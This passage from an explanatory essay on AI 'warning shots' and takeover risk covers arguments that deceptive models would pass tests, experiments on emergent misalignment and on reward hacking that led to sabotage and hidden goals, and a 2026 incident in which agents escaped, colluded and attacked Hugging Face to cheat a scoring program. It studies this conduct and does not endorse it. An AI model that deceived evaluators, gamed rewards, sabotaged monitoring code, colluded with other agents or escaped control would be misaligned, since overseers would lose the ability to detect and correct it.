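|---|---|
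| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| Zero | 10% |

A model that deceives clumsily would almost certainly slip at least once in 1,000 tests, so a clean record nearly rules it out, but a model that deceives perfectly would pass every test and go undetected. Real tests are also not independent. A model that can recognize one test can probably recognize many similar ones, so 1,000 tests may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

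Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even honest good behavior in weak systems would not be enough. Readers discussing *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quote the fullest version of the argument, from the book's website. Two of its premises are that AI will at some point be able to kill everyone and that developers can safely test their methods only before that point. The others are that a real opportunity to take over changes an AI's situation in ways no test can convincingly imitate, and that nobody understands AI well enough to predict how it will behave after the change.

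They compare this to giving a co-worker named Bob mock power over a town before making him dictator of a country. The townspeople could still beat Bob up if he abused his position, so his restraint there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might not learn the right lesson from an early disaster. NASA recovered from the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts, because its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause. AI companies cannot trace a model's misbehavior to its cause, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. An early disaster would also come from a fairly weak system, and companies could blame its weakness. For example, if a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, companies might argue that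 the world needed better AI for defense.

### Why weaker systems might fail first

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) considers the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven. A common objection is that the argument assumes a sharp line between systems that can win and systems that cannot. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* calls this an implicit assumption of the book. If AI improves gradually and different companies build systems of different quality, some system will probably misbehave before it can get away with it.

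The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a version of this case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He expected that if it is hard to train AI not to seek power, weaker or less careful systems would reveal the problem and give people a chance to respond. This expectation mattered to his estimates. He estimated that if misaligned systems seeking power had caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, there was a 40 percent chance that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and a 60 percent chance that something would stop it. But he also warned that recognizing a problem is different from solving it, and that a repair might remove the behavior only in tests.

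A system might act on purpose before it was likely to succeed. If it expected its developers to replace it soon, a 10 percent chance of success now could be better than none later. The first systems to try would often be those that most overestimated their chances, so their attempts might look too foolish to take seriously.

An alignment researcher in the discussion of the *non-review* argued that a sudden betrayal is unlikely because a model would have to develop covert aims, care only about taking over, identify with later models and wait for one of them to act. Each generation would also have to hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. The researcher thought people were more likely to see many growing failures and explain them away than to see none.

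Others in the discussion replied that preventing these visible failures may be a different problem from preventing a takeover. Developers who learn to stop jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into breaking its rules, would still have to show that their methods work on a system that could take over. Developers might also improve their monitoring after every failure and still miss one at the last level of capability, where they could not try again. The researcher answered that there is no single last level, because companies keep giving models longer tasks and more autonomy.

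Both replies have some merit. Gradual progress should produce more failures to learn from, but it doesn't guarantee that the latest repair will prevent another one. The comparison with engineering supports the pessimists here, since the repairs to the foam, Autopilot and OpenAI's shared service each removed a detail of the previous failure without fixing its cause.

Correcting visible failures may also make the remaining ones harder to find. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July 2026 intrusion, raised this problem in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*. If a company withdraws every model it catches misbehaving and tries a slightly different training method, it may end up with a method whose failures don't show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 trained models are misaligned and tests expose 15 of them. Discarding those 15 lowers the share of misaligned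 models from 20 percent to about 6 percent. But the tests miss the five that remain, so the company's incident record is now clean.

### Handling AI risks as they appear

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving companies and regulators time to deal with problems as they arise. In their view, a system will have to work well on less important decisions before a company lets it make important ones, and a system that badly misreads instructions will fail those early trials. They treat deception as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

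Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system hiding its aims would pass the early trials too. But Narayanan and Kapoor also favor audits, monitoring, and limits on what AI systems can access, which can work even if the system has bad intentions. Replit's separation of its databases was a safeguard of this kind.

The July intrusion is harder to explain under the view, summarized in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not while they develop it. Most of the hacking came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Proponents of this view could answer that a test connected to a real network is a kind of deployment, and that better isolation is an ordinary engineering remedy. This is reasonable, but it means that companies need those safeguards before they have a product, when outsiders have fewer chances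 to notice a problem.

### Experiments on whether one kind of misbehavior predicts others

If a model that cheats on tests is also more likely to deceive or sabotage people, a minor incident can warn of a different and more serious one. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found evidence for such a connection, which they called emergent misalignment.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure programs, without mentioning the security flaws. They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. The retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

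Betley and colleagues used several comparisons to find the cause:

- A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned.
- A model trained on the same insecure code did not either, if the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The insecure code itself was therefore not enough, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.
- A model trained to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it.

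In the experiment with the trigger, a developer who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong, which should worry anyone who relies on testing. Before publishing, the researchers asked colleagues to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The colleagues rated the real results among the most surprising, so specialists had not foreseen this connection.

The study has clear limits. The researchers trained the model only on bad examples, which no company would do deliberately. They chose the eight questions partly because the answers were striking, and the rate of misbehavior was about 6 percent on a broader set written in advance. The misbehavior also occurred only in the model's answers and involved no actions.

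Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to real training. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. One cheat made a program exit early with a signal that all its tests had passed. At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores got worse on every measure of misalignment, although nobody had trained it to do anything else wrong.

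When the researchers asked this model to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. When they simply asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding its actual goals. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who checked only conversations would have thought the training had fixed the problem, which is roughly what critics of testing worry about.

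Changing the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, although the model still cheated. The model had apparently learned less about being a system that breaks rules, which fits the result from the computer security class.

Anthropic made cheating much easier to learn than usual by supplying the documents and choosing vulnerable tasks. The study therefore shows that reward hacking can lead to sabotage, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

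Work published in 2026 strengthened the basic finding. The study by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* that January, reported that GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o, gave misaligned answers about half the time. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues offered an explanation in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They found that a model could learn to give bad advice in only one field, but learning to be bad in general was a more efficient and stable solution, so training tended to produce it.

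Given these experiments, reward hacking is a more important precursor than it looks, but it is hard to use as a warning. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) reports that METR found cheating in at least one in six of leading models' successes on its hardest tasks, and that the British government's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. If every model does this, a developer cannot use it to decide which model to hold back. Differences in how often models cheat, and in whether they treat cheating as forbidden, might be more informative.

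The July agents' attack on Hugging Face is only weak evidence that cheating spreads into other kinds of misbehavior. The agents attacked in order to cheat, so the attack was a much more serious form of the same behavior, and the outside investigators did not find that the agents wanted to harm people.

### The 2026 intrusion as a test of foresight

A week after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune that it was an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected such an incident. She thought policymakers had focused on testing models before release and overlooked how companies used unreleased models internally. She proposed running the same safety tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models inside each company.

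Toner wrote after the event, so hindsight could have distorted her account. The public record offers some support for her account. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists earlier events that, in its author's view, should have made the danger clear.

| Event | What it had in common with the July intrusion |
|---|---|
| November 2025: Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code to automate 80 to 90 percent of their work in several operations | An agent carried out most of a real attack, though people directed it |
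| December 2025 to February 2026: an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies | The same, with hundreds of millions of stolen records |
| April 2026: Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox and posted on public web pages | A model got out of a test and took an action nobody had requested |
| July 1, 2026: researchers described JadePuffer, an apparently automated ransomware attacker | Agents could carry out an attack from start to finish |

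Like any list made afterward, this one leaves out alarming reports that led to nothing, but it still shows that someone could reasonably have predicted an escape and an attack. None of these events involved hundreds of separate agents organizing themselves, which is what surprised Cotra. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. The experts therefore seem to have foreseen the kind of event but not its scale.

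Cotra had also not expected the agents to take risks for one another. To learn how the scoring program worked, some agents had to submit their own tasks early or risk breaking them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she described one agent that gave in to pressure from the others even though it still had a large budget for its task. It reasoned that its own prospects were already poor: "Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents had little to lose because they believed the scoring program would fail them anyway.

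This weakens the argument that models are unlikely to act on behalf of other models. It doesn't show that a model would wait years for a successor, since these agents were working on the same problem at the same time. The agents clearly met only part of the first of the five premises behind the treacherous turn, in that they pursued aims OpenAI had not intended. They tried to deceive a scoring program but made little effort to hide from people, and they attacked within days.

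Cotra attributes the clarity of the warning to the lack of concealment, and she doubts that a later warning will be as clear. Future agents may pay more attention to the people watching them, alter logs more skillfully, or reason in a form that nobody can read. They may also do damage inside the company that runs them, where no outside victim would report it. CNAS warns that companies face less pressure to disclose incidents that stay within their own systems. Fewer reported incidents after July 2026 could therefore be the result of better safeguards or of more effective concealment.

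Cotra judged that the intrusion was more than halfway from the reward hacking of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This describes how far the agents' behavior had progressed, but nobody has calculated the probability that they would go the rest of the way. The NRC put the chance of core damage in the 1977 Davis-Besse incident at only 1 in 1,000, even though the plant had gone through most of the steps toward a melted core.

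Some people took comfort from the limited damage in the Hugging Face incident. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objected that cancer may first appear as a mild cough, which doesn't make the cancer mild. This argument is good for hacking, because it is widely accepted that hackers can do great harm, but weaker for an AI takeover, because people disagree about whether that risk is real.

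A warning also has to change what people do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists several conditions for this, including that the event surprises people, that they attribute it to AI, and that it makes them want to restrain AI development rather than speed it up. The essay concludes that there may never be a warning that produces an adequate response. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that "it won't be news" when AIs try harder to escape.

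The July intrusion was major news. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies soon signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. That was a notable response, although the letter did not ask for a slowdown itself. Toner had already told Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, that OpenAI should share far more so that people could learn from the incident "rather than blowing past it."

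Forecasts written in advance would test foresight better than people's memories of having expected what happened in July. Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, made one that August in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects companies to let AI agents respond to outages on their own, and he predicts that agents will one day face an outage they can't handle and make it worse. The people who step in, he says, will have to understand both the original fault and what the agents have done, and may also have to counteract agents that are still trying to help.

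Hochstein gave no date, but at the end of August 2026 Cotra expected that within six months, by the end of February 2027, the most capable agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.
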